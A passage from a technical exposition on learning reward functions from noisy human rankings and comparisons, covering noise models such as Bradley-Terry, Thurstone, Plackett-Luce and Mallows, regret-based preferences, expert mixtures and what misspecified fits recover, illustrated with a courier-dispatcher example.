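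The examples in this result have relevance scores for the labels rather than full rankings, which are harder to collect. More importantly, the theorem is about the number of examples, not computing time. Under the theorem, a learner can pick the rule with the lowest error on its sample, but finding that rule can be as hard as minimizing the number of violations.

### Why random errors are easier than arbitrary ones

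Agnostic learning has to work even if an adversary places the errors where they mislead the learner most. In *Linear Label Ranking with Bounded Noise*, Fotakis, Kalavasis and colleagues study a milder case in which a true linear ranking exists and the expert's errors are random. They assume that in any observed ranking, each pair is in the wrong order with probability at most e, where e is less than one half. The error rate can vary between pairs and inputs within this limit. Because the correct order of every pair is still the more likely one, errors can make the true ranking harder to find but can't make another ranking look better in the long run.

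They also assume that the input's features follow a standard normal distribution. Their method then has four steps:

1. Split each ranking of k labels into its k(k − 1)/2 pairs.
2. For each pair of labels, learn a half-space that predicts which label comes first, using an existing algorithm that tolerates bounded errors.
3. For a new input, combine the predictions into one ranking. The predictions can form cycles, so this step uses an approximation algorithm for the feedback arc set problem.
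4. Replace the half-spaces with a single list of weights per label, by solving a convex program that makes the differences between these lists point in nearly the same directions as the half-spaces.

With ten labels, step 4 reduces 45 lists of weights to ten. The final ranking puts at most a share ε of the pairs in the wrong order on average, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rankings required grows in proportion to

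d × log(k/δ) / (ε × (1 − 2e)⁶),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features doubles it, whereas adding labels hardly matters. The error rate matters far more. Compared with error-free rankings, the formula gives about 4 times as many at a 10% error rate, 21 times as many at 20%, 244 times at 30% and 15,625 times at 40%. This is only an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer.

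The guarantee also depends on the assumption about features. For arbitrary features, Fotakis and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can get an error rate below about e, even if the expert makes far fewer mistakes on most pairs. The limit on e, like the one in Nowak's method, rules out experts who are almost indifferent between some options.

### Fitting ratings by their ranks

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask people to rate one behaviour at a time, for example as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). Since every behaviour has a single rating, the ratings can't form a cycle, but they can still contain mistakes, and there may be no reward function in the class that fits them.

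At each training step, the learner picks one behaviour from each rating class, computes each behaviour's total reward under the current reward function, and ranks the behaviours by that total, from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating. If three behaviours have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the reward function gives them ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Exact ranks change only in jumps, so the method uses a smooth approximation, which lets the learner work out how to adjust the reward.

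Kharyal and colleagues prove a theorem about this loss, assuming that the ratings contain no noise, the true reward is in the hypothesis class, and the computed ranks are exact. Under these assumptions, a reward function minimizes the loss exactly when it scores every behaviour above all the behaviours with lower ratings, so minimizing the loss is another way to find the version space. The researchers call the result complete and minimal because it keeps every reward function that fits the ratings and no others. A second theorem allows small errors in the computed ranks.

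The paper assumes throughout that the true reward is in the class, but the proof needs only some member of the class to reach zero loss. The theorem therefore still holds if a wrong reward function happens to fit all the ratings. If no member reaches zero, the version space is empty. The loss still has a minimum, but minimizing it produces a compromise that the theorem doesn't cover.

For the order b, c, a, the ratings are 2 for b, 1 for c and 0 for a. Any positive weight swaps b and c, for a loss of 0.67, while any negative weight moves a from last to first, for a loss of 2. The learner therefore picks a positive weight, as it would if it minimized the number of violations. In longer lists the two criteria can favour different weights, because a behaviour two places out adds four times as much to the loss as a behaviour one place out.

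For noisy ratings, Kharyal and colleagues show that the expected loss is smallest when each behaviour's rank equals its average rating. These ranks preserve the correct order if better behaviours still receive higher ratings on average. This is usually true when errors are random, but may not be when there is a systematic bias. The argument also assumes that the reward function can produce these ranks.

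The method also worked with ratings from real people, which surely contained some errors. Eight participants rated clips of simulated robots, using between 4 and 12 rating classes. A one-legged hopping robot trained on the resulting rewards earned an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 when trained with an earlier method that also learns from ratings.

### Enlarging the class

Adding the square of the speed as a feature makes the order b, c, a possible without slack. It also lets the learner apply the preference for a moderate pace to new speeds, whereas a slack of 1.5η on option b affects only b. Per-option slack also enlarges the class of reward functions, adding one parameter for every option.

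The new feature might fit a mistake in the expert's answers. One check is to set aside some comparisons, fit the reward with and without the feature on the rest, and see which version better predicts the held-out answers. The feature should improve these predictions if it reflects what the expert wants, but not if it fits a few slips. This check requires enough comparisons to set some aside, and it works poorly if the held-out answers contain the same systematic mistakes.

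### Returning to the expert

Decision analysts, who help people make choices with several competing aims, often ask the decision maker to resolve conflicting statements. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003), in *Resolving Inconsistencies Among Constraints on the Parameters of an MCDA Model*, look for sets of statements whose removal would make the rest consistent. The decision maker then chooses which set to withdraw.

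With the order b, c, a, there are two smallest sets of preferences the dispatcher can withdraw. Withdrawing the preference for b over c leaves a positive weight on speed, and withdrawing the preferences for b and c over a leaves a negative one. Every automatic repair described so far that keeps the single feature gives speed a positive weight, so the courier would always drive as fast as possible. But this dispatcher may like a moderate pace best and refuse to withdraw anything. That refusal would show that the features are at fault, which no calculation on the three answers could have revealed.

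If a set of comparisons with d features conflicts, then some group of at most d + 1 of them already conflicts, counting any limits on the weights as comparisons. The multipliers from the infeasibility test can identify such a group, so the learner can show the expert only those answers. With ten features, the expert never has to review more than 11 answers to find a mistake, even if the conflict arose among thousands.

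Asking the expert to review answers takes little work only when mistakes are rare. With 150 comparisons, a 1% error rate produces one or two wrong answers on average, so the expert might review 10 to 20 answers. A 10% error rate produces about 15 wrong answers, and reviewing up to 11 answers for each could mean 165 questions, more than asking all 150 again. Automatic repair makes more sense then, and it may be the only option if the rankings came from thousands of annotators who are no longer available.

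Experts can also resolve a conflict badly. An expert with no settled preference may withdraw whichever answer seems easiest to give up, leaving answers that look consistent but are no more accurate. To reduce this risk, the learner can ask the conflicting questions again, mixed in with others, without mentioning the conflict.

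## Probability models of ranking errors

Any learner that expects mistakes can lower the probability of a conflicting reward function instead of discarding it, as in noisy binary search. Suppose the courier's learner sets the dial to t = 0.5 three times, which amounts to asking whether θ exceeds 0.5, and the dispatcher answers yes, no and no. The version space is empty after the second answer. But if the learner knows that the dispatcher is wrong 10% of the time, it can work out how probable these answers are in each case:

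- If θ is above 0.5, the first answer is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009.
- If θ is below 0.5, the first answer is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081.

If both cases were equally likely at the start, the probability that θ is below 0.5 is now 0.081 / (0.009 + 0.081) = 0.9. The yes and one of the noes cancel out, so this is the same probability as after a single no.

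This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for every list of weights w, and multiplies it by the probability that an expert with those weights would give each answer:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × … × P(answer m | w).

The sign ∝ means the learner then rescales the results to add up to 1. Nowak's noisy binary search makes the same update if the error rate it uses matches the expert's true error rate.

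The factors P(answer | w) come from a noise model. Multiplying them makes sense only if the errors are independent. If the dispatcher misreads the screen the same way twice, the learner will count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

### A constant error rate

The simplest noise model gives every question the same error rate e. The expert picks the option with the higher reward with probability 1 − e, and the other one with probability e.

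If w conflicts with k of the m answers, the probability of all m answers given w is (1 − e)^(m−k) × e^k. As long as e is below one half, each conflict lowers this probability by the same factor. If all weights were equally likely at the start, the most probable ones are those that conflict with the fewest answers. Finding them is the same hard computation as before.

The model fails when some questions are harder than others. If θ = 0.3, it assigns the dispatcher a 10% error rate both at t = 0.301, where the two options are almost tied, and at t = 0.9.

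### Error rates that depend on the difference in reward

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people perceive each option's value with a random error and pick whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / (σ√2)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

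The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function instead:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same account of perception if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Ernst Zermelo with introducing the model in 1929, more than two decades before Bradley and Terry. In this model, the difference in reward between two options determines the odds that the expert prefers one to the other. If the expert prefers A to B with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with the same odds, the odds for A over C must be 9 to 1.

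Both models assume that one score per option explains every comparison. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability. But as Fang and colleagues point out, Bradley-Terry has one fewer free parameter than there are options, so here it has only nine. If the expert usually prefers A to B and B to C, both models require a preference for A over C at least as strong as the stronger of the other two. A dispatcher with cyclic preferences, who usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, breaks this rule.

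### The rationality parameter

Robotics researchers often multiply the reward difference by a number β, the rationality parameter, and call the result the Boltzmann model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B)).

*B-Pref* (2021) is a benchmark with simulated human teachers. At β = 0 a teacher chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the teacher always picks the option with the higher reward. Other teachers flip a fixed share of their answers, or are short-sighted and give more weight to the end of a clip.

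The answers alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward, because only their product appears in the formula. Doubling β and halving every weight leaves all the probabilities the same, so most learners set β to 1 and let the weights grow or shrink. Larger weights then mean that the expert answers more consistently, whereas the scale of w makes no difference to a noiseless ranking.

This works only if the weights can be rescaled. The courier's weights must add up to 1, so with β = 1 the dispatcher would be wrong 45% of the time at t = 0.5, compared with 10% when β = 11. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note a similar problem when the learner minimizes another quantity along with the prediction error. Rescaling the reward could then affect that quantity, whereas changing β would not.

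Researchers who simulate experts have to choose β themselves. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) set it so that about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward. An expert simulated this way follows the Boltzmann model exactly, which a real person may not.

### Slips on easy questions

Under the Boltzmann model, experts almost never make mistakes when one option is much better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's comparisons of clips lasting one or two seconds. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the Bradley-Terry probability p to 0.9p + 0.05. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making an error, however large the difference in reward. Random answers are right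 half the time, so the error rate in this model never falls below 5%.

The table shows how often a dispatcher with θ = 0.3 gives the wrong answer under each model. The first three models have the same error rate at t = 0.5.

| Noise model | t = 0.35 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Thurstone | 37% | 10% | 0.006% |
| Bradley-Terry (β = 11) | 37% | 10% | 0.14% |
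| Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | 38% | 14% | 5.1% |

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models give similar probabilities on hard questions but not on easy ones. Suppose the dispatcher presses the wrong button at t = 0.9 and picks A. If θ were 0.9, the options would be tied, and this answer would have a probability of one half. The slip therefore favours θ = 0.9 over the true value by 365 to 1 under Bradley-Terry and by more than 8,000 to 1 under Thurstone. With the random-answer term, the ratio is only about 10 to 1, which one or two correct answers can offset.

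Each model also corresponds to a way of adding up violations. For large violations, the Bradley-Terry penalty (the negative logarithm of the answer's probability) grows in proportion to their size, much like the total shortfall that Nasipuri and colleagues minimized, while the Thurstone penalty grows roughly with the square of their size. The random-answer term caps the penalty, so a very large violation adds little more than a moderate one, and the total is a compromise between the violations' combined size and their number.

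### Probabilities for whole rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. The expert picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. At each step, an option's probability is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the remaining options. For three options,

P(A, B, C) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B + e^r_C) × e^r_B / (e^r_B + e^r_C).

Earlier, the dispatcher ranked four options with scores of 0.35, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.14. With the scores multiplied by 11, the model gives that ranking a probability of only 21%. The ranking that swaps the last two options, which are almost tied, has a probability of 18%.

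The Mallows model needs no rewards. It assumes a true ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it:

P(ranking) ∝ φ^d,

where d is the number of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, explain it as a constant error rate applied to rankings, an idea that goes back to Condorcet. The expert compares every pair, getting each one right with probability p, and starts again from scratch if the answers contain a cycle. This gives φ = (1 − p)/p.

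Under this model, the most probable true ranking is the one that disagrees with the observed rankings on the fewest pairs in total, so finding it again means solving the feedback arc set problem. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no other method can recover the true ranking as reliably from fewer rankings. The number of rankings required grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, whereas ordering the options by how often each comes first can take exponentially many.

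The model's weakness is that it doesn't account for how much better one option is than another. It makes swapping first and second place as likely as swapping second and third, even if the first option is far ahead and the other two are nearly tied.

### The same three options under each model

Suppose an expert prefers A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. The models predict different results for A against C:

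- Constant error rate: 75%
- Mallows: 87%
- Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce: 90%
- Thurstone: 91%

The Mallows figure is higher than 75% because the expert starts over whenever an attempt contains a cycle. With p = 0.75, about 19% of attempts contain a cycle, and three quarters of those cycles include a preference for C over A. Discarding these attempts removes many of the answers in which C beats A, but leaves the proportions for the other two pairs unchanged.

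The expert's choices between A and C could therefore show which model fits, though some of the models' predictions differ only slightly. Telling 90% from 91% would take nearly 3,000 answers, so the choice between Bradley-Terry and Thurstone usually matters only for mistakes on easy questions.

Complete rankings give a finer comparison:

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 51.9% | 51.9% |
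| A, C, B | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| B, A, C | 20.8% | 17.3% |
| C, A, B | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| B, C, A | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| C, B, A | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The models differ only when the expert mistakenly ranks B first. Under Plackett-Luce, the expert then chooses between A and C, and correctly places A above C 90% of the time. Under Mallows, a ranking's probability depends on how many pairs are in the wrong order. B, C, A has two wrong pairs and B, A, C has one, which makes B, C, A a third as likely, so the expert places A above C 75% of the time.

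### Similar options

Plackett-Luce relies on Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) credits the standard objection to Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Adding a near-copy of one option should mostly take choices away from the original, but under the axiom it takes them from every option in proportion to that option's probability. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after the example of painting half of a city's buses a new colour, which should not make car drivers switch to the bus.

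This objection applies especially to robot trajectories, because any path has countless near-copies. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) describes two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on each side. Under the Boltzmann model, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding two near-copies of the right path lowers the left path's chance to 25%.

An experiment tested this on people recruited online. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A separate group of 37 people saw one good path on the left and three on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would choose the left, but 41% did.

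Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each path's e^r by the total similarity between that path and all the available ones, including itself. If the three paths on the right are treated as identical, each gets a third of its former weight, so adding copies doesn't change the left path's probability. This predicts 47.5%, which is closer to the result, but with 37 people the true share could be from about 25% to 57%. The study is therefore good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, but it can't show that this correction is right.

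Similarity between options matters even when only two are compared. Suppose two courier runs are identical except that one is a second faster. The dispatcher will pick the faster run nearly every time, even though the difference in reward is tiny. The same dispatcher might be torn between either run and a very different one of about equal reward. Bradley-Terry can't represent both facts, because it would give all these pairs probabilities close to 50%. Thurstone's approach can, if it allows the errors for similar options to be correlated.

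### What errors reveal about the size of a preference

Noise can give the learner information that perfect answers would not. Suppose the courier's learner can use only the dial setting t = 0.5. If the dispatcher never makes mistakes, they always pick B, and the learner finds out only that θ is below 0.5. A dispatcher who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 11 instead picks A 10% of the time, a frequency that only θ = 0.3 produces. After 100 answers, 10 of them A, the learner could estimate that θ is between roughly 0.21 and 0.35.

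*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If an expert compares all possible fragments of behaviour infinitely often, with Boltzmann noise of a known β, the frequencies of the expert's choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. Noiseless comparisons of the same fragments never determine the scale of the reward. In some environments they leave much more undetermined, because any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zeros at zero results in the same comparisons.

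Error-free comparisons may not show a learner whether to take a risk. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better, with an average of 0.5. If the prize were 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. In both cases, an expert who compares the outcomes without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, so the learner gets the same answers.

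An expert who makes errors provides a clue about whether the prize outweighs the loss. With β = 0.2, the expert prefers winning 11 to safety 90.0% of the time, and safety to losing 10 only 88.1% of the time, because the prize is larger than the loss. With a prize of 9, the first figure would be 85.8%, below the second. But the learner would need about 2,000 answers to each question to distinguish 90.0% from 88.1% with reasonable confidence. Asking the expert to compare the risky action itself with the safe one would take far fewer answers, provided the expert can judge gambles.

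All of this depends on knowing the form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues emphasize. If the constant-error model were true, the learner could infer nothing about how far θ is below 0.5 from an error rate of 10% at t = 0.5. If the dispatcher followed the Boltzmann model with β = 5.5 but the learner assumed β = 11, the learner would estimate θ as 0.3 from the same error rate when the true value is 0.1.

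The data must also contain repeated or overlapping comparisons that reveal errors. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove that fitting Bradley-Terry to one consistent ranking of three behaviours gives the middle one a reward exactly halfway between the other two. For any fixed gap between best and worst, the midpoint makes the three pairwise answers most probable, whatever the true rewards are.

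Chen and colleagues studied a method that adds random actions to a robot's policy and assumes that more randomness means worse behaviour. The method would give behaviours with 0%, 1% and 100% random actions the same evenly spaced rewards as behaviours with 0%, 50% and 100%. They instead fitted an S-shaped curve to the relationship between randomness and performance. Across ten simulated tasks, the curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% under the older method's assumption.

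### The limits of ideal preference data

Perfect answers in unlimited numbers can still leave a learner far from the best available behaviour. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a language model that has several strategies for answering questions but can't always tell which strategy suits which question. Here is a case like one of theirs, in which the model can't tell three questions apart and has to use one strategy for all of them:

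| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is the best overall, although the expert never ranks it first. The expert ranks the strategies A, C, B on the first two questions and B, C, A on the third. If C were worth only 0.1 on each question, the rankings would be the same but A would be the best overall. No method can distinguish these two situations from rankings alone. Standard preference training amounts to giving each strategy two points for a first place and one for a second, so it chooses A in both situations.

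Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and learning method, there is some task on which the result falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They assume that there are many more possible questions than strategies.

The size of this worst case depends on what values are possible. In voting theory, distortion is the ratio of the best achievable value to the value obtained from rankings. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) reports that distortion can grow with the square of the number of candidates for a voting rule without randomness. But if candidates and voters are points in space, and each voter's loss is the distance to the winner, the best rule is never off by more than a factor of 3.

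Noise doesn't necessarily help the learner. Zhao and colleagues consider experts who prefer A to B with probability u_A / (u_A + u_B), where u is an option's value. This is a Bradley-Terry model with the value in place of e^r. The learner can infer only the ratios between values from how often experts prefer each option. An expert would prefer 0.9 to 0.3 as often as 0.003 to 0.001, so the learner can't tell that the first choice matters 300 times as much. The theorem for this kind of noise gives a shortfall that grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

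A few numerical judgments can remove most of the distortion. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a constant, and the number of numerical questions it requires grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of options. In practice, annotators could say how strong a preference is or flag especially poor answers.

### Preferences based on regret

Noise models also have to specify what the expert is comparing. The usual assumption is that people compare the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

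regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that the robot could still collect from that position. The probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

Suppose the courier loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination, so V(start) = −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away.

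- Towards: the rewards add up to −2 and V(end) = −3, so regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0.
- Away: the rewards add up to −2 and V(end) = −7, so regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

The rewards in the two clips add up to the same total, so the usual model predicts a 50% chance of preferring either one. The regret model predicts a 98% chance of preferring the first, which is surely closer to what a dispatcher would say.

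Another problem with the usual model is that adding 2 points to every step doesn't change its predicted preferences between clips of equal length, because both sums change by the same amount. But the courier would now earn 1 point per step, and the best policy would be never to arrive. The regret model distinguishes these two rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers it always recovers a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the answers contain no noise.

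They also collected preferences from people recruited online, who watched a simulated delivery vehicle navigate a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the sum of rewards did, and the resulting policies matched the preferences better. But the model assumes that people recognize optimal behaviour when they see it, which is reasonable in a small grid and much less so in a hard task. It is also harder to compute, because V changes with each candidate reward function. The two models give identical probabilities for complete runs from the same starting point if actions have deterministic outcomes.

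### Mixtures of experts

If several people answer and the learner doesn't know who gave which answer, it can fit a mixture. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, give the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, another shelf is for cooked meals and the third is for toys, so people disagree about the best place. Their model assumes M experts, each with their own weights, and says that expert j provides a share α_j of the rankings:

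P(ranking) = α_1 × P_1(ranking) + … + α_M × P_M(ranking),

where P_j is the Plackett-Luce probability under expert j's weights. The "experts" can also be one person in different moods, such as a timid driver who becomes aggressive when in a hurry.

The learner can't list every combination of weights and shares, so Myers and colleagues draw a sample in which more probable combinations appear more often. The method starts from one combination and repeatedly proposes a random change. It always accepts a change that makes the combination more probable. If a change makes the combination a third as probable, for example, the method accepts it a third of the time.

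The method looks for a next question that the sampled combinations would each answer confidently but differently. Looking only for uncertain answers would lead to questions about near-ties, where every combination predicts even odds and the answer reveals little.

As with the group split between two opposite orders, pairwise comparisons may not be enough to separate the experts. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns that if different mixtures predict the same data, the groups a learner finds can be dramatically different from the real ones. Myers and colleagues use a theorem from this line of work, which guarantees that rankings of K options can identify M experts, apart from exceptional cases, if

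M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The exclamation mark denotes a factorial. Rankings of six options are enough for two experts, and rankings of ten are enough for 24. Shorter rankings may also work, since the guarantee only gives a sufficient length. It also assumes unlimited data, so a small number of rankings may not be enough, whatever their length.

Mixture models also require choosing the number of experts. *MoPLEx* (2026), which fits mixtures to rankings of text, fixes this number in advance. Its experts can represent different criteria as well as different people. For example, scores for helpfulness barely distinguish rankings based on truthfulness, so a single set of scores can't describe both.

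### Can behaviour separate a reward from errors?

Every method described so far assumes something about the expert's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such assumptions are unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p, the process that turns R into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R).

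The first step of the argument is that any reward function R fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces exactly what the person does. The learner therefore can't rule out any reward function by observation alone. Whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible loss.

The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R), and find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

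- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these explanations contain almost nothing else. A realistic account of someone's values and biases needs more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or wine. We also can't use simplicity to tell a realistic explanation from its opposite, in which the person has the reward −R and a planner that tries to minimize it, because adding two minus signs takes hardly any code.

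In the courier example, a dispatcher who picks B 90% of the time at t = 0.5 may value smoothness more and be wrong 10% of the time, or may value speed more and be wrong 90% of the time. After the answers yes, no and no, the probability that θ is below 0.5 is 90% if we assume a 10% error rate, and 10% if we assume a 90% error rate. The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of both β and the weights leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. In either model, collecting more answers can't show which explanation is right.

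Armstrong and Mindermann give a simple proof that any reward fits any behaviour. They conjecture that realistic explanations are much more complex, and support this with evidence such as disagreements between cultures about what counts as rational. Their results hold only for programming languages they consider reasonable, because the choice of language affects which programs count as short.

The reply is that a learner needs only modest assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data. People routinely judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Since the argument applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. For rankings, few people would object to assuming that experts are right more often than wrong, and this rules out the opposite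 explanation.

That assumption doesn't account for biases that always point the same way. Suppose the screen makes speed easier to see than smoothness, so a dispatcher with θ = 0.3 answers as if θ were 0.4. At t = 0.35 this dispatcher is wrong most of the time, and the answers look exactly like those of someone whose true value is 0.4. The learner could redesign the screen and ask again, but if the answers changed, it would still need a reason to trust one screen more than the other.

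## What the fitted reward represents when the probability model is wrong

If a learner keeps only the reward functions consistent with every answer, having none left shows that no reward function fits. Fitting a noise model gives no such signal. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable, and it returns one even for an expert whose preferences form a cycle. Conflicting answers make the Bradley-Terry model easier to fit, because without them the learner could keep making the answers more probable by doubling all the rewards.

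If the expert doesn't follow the assumed model, the fitted rewards can't be estimates of the expert's true rewards in the usual sense, but they are still the solution to a well-defined mathematical problem.

### The closest model in KL divergence

Suppose the expert prefers A to B with probability p, and the model predicts q. The average loss per answer is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. The amount by which the loss exceeds that minimum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

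D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The KL divergence between the true probability p and the predicted probability is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. It is larger for an overconfident prediction than for an equally distant cautious one. If p is 0.7, the divergence is 0.08 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.15 for a prediction of 0.9.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training minimizes the average KL divergence over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. The weights make no difference if the model can match every probability, because the average then falls to zero. Otherwise, improving the prediction for one pair worsens it for another, and the pairs compared most often get the better predictions. More comparisons from the same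 distribution only bring the fit closer to this compromise.

### Two examples with three options

When every option has its own score and the data compare all pairs equally often, each option's total predicted wins under the best fit equal its total actual wins. This follows from setting the slope of the loss to zero, and it makes small cases easy to solve.

Suppose an expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Each option wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, so its two win rates add up to 1. Because these totals are equal, the fitted rewards are equal too, and the model predicts 1/2 for every pair. The KL divergence from the expert's probabilities to the model's is 0.057 nats per pair. An expert who chose by coin flip would produce the same fitted rewards.

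The tie depends on the equal weights. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the fitted rewards are 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. Doubling the comparisons of B with C instead puts B first, and doubling only those of C with A puts C first. Whoever assembles the data set therefore determines which option ranks first, perhaps without knowing it.

In the second example, the expert prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7. The preferences contain no cycle, and an expert with a constant error rate of 30% would produce these probabilities. But under Bradley-Terry, odds of 7 to 3 for each of the first two pairs imply odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, or a probability of 0.84. The model therefore can't match all three probabilities. Its best fit gives A a reward of 0.58, B 0 and C −0.58, and it predicts probabilities of about 0.64 for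 each of the first two pairs and 0.76 for A over C.

This fit gets the order right but the probabilities wrong. If the data compared A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the predictions would be about 0.61 for A and B, 0.61 for B and C, and 0.71 for A and C. The sizes of the reward gaps depend on the noise model and the mix of pairs. This is harmless if a learner needs only the order, but not if it has to weigh a small chance of C against a large chance of B.

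### When the fit is exact

Pukdee and colleagues also describe data that the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. One sufficient condition is that the winner and the loser of each comparison come independently from two separate sources. The reward of an answer y is then

r(y) = ln(p₊(y) / p₋(y)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the source of winners and the source of losers produce y.

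Some developers build preference data by labelling a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's as losers. If the strong model gives a certain answer 3% of the time and the weak one 1% of the time, that answer's fitted reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The reward therefore measures which model probably wrote the answer. A correct but blunt answer that the weak model gives more often than the strong one gets a negative reward, and the fit is still perfect. So a good fit doesn't show that the reward reflects anyone's preferences.

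### Triangle-curl

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from that model. Let f(A, B) be the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) that the expert prefers A to B. Under Bradley-Terry, f(A, B) equals A's reward minus B's, so the log-odds around any triangle cancel out. The curl of a triangle is

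f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A),

and the triangle-curl is the average of its square over triples of responses drawn at random. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model.

The cycle with probabilities of 2/3 has a curl of 3 ln 2, or 2.08. The second example has no cycle, but its curl is 0.85. Any set of log-odds splits into a part that scores can produce and a part that runs in a circle:

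| Pair | Log-odds | From scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| A over C | 0.85 | 1.13 | −0.28 |

The circular part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. Scores cannot reproduce any of it, because the score differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A always sum to zero.

A larger neural network doesn't help with this. It can compute more complicated scores, but it still gives each response one score and compares responses by subtraction. Wills and colleagues prove that the loss of the best available scores exceeds the smallest possible loss by at most

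(1/8) × the scores' approximation error + (1/24) × the triangle-curl.

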